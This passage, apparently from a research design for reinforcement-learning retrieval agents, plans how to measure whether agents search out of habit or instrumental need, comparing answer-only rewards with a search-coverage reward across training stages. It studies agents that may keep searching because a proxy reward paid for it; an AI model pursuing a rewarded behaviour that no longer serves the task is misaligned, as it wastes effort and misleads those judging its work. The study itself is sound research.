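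With 500 questions per condition, the standard error of each percentage would be at most about 2.2 points within a single run. Variation between training runs would probably be larger, so the researchers should compare averages across the five runs. They should also run every test on the untrained model.

The agents should be tested at several stages of training. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, accuracy usually peaked in the first half of longer runs and then declined. If repetition creates search habits, S should fall as training continues, even while accuracy stays the same. Agents with a search reward may also practise searching more, so it would be fairer to compare agents after the same number of searches as well as at the same training step.

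If the agents rewarded only for answers had a high S and those that kept the coverage reward had a low one, unrewarded searching would be better evidence of instrumental gathering, because it would stop when it no longer helped. If both had a low S on familiar questions, both rewards would have produced something like a habit. That habit would be more interesting in the agents rewarded only for answers, because nobody had rewarded searching itself. If the agents whose coverage reward was subtracted behaved like those rewarded only for answers, the problem would be letting agents keep the search reward, not giving them feedback on their searches.
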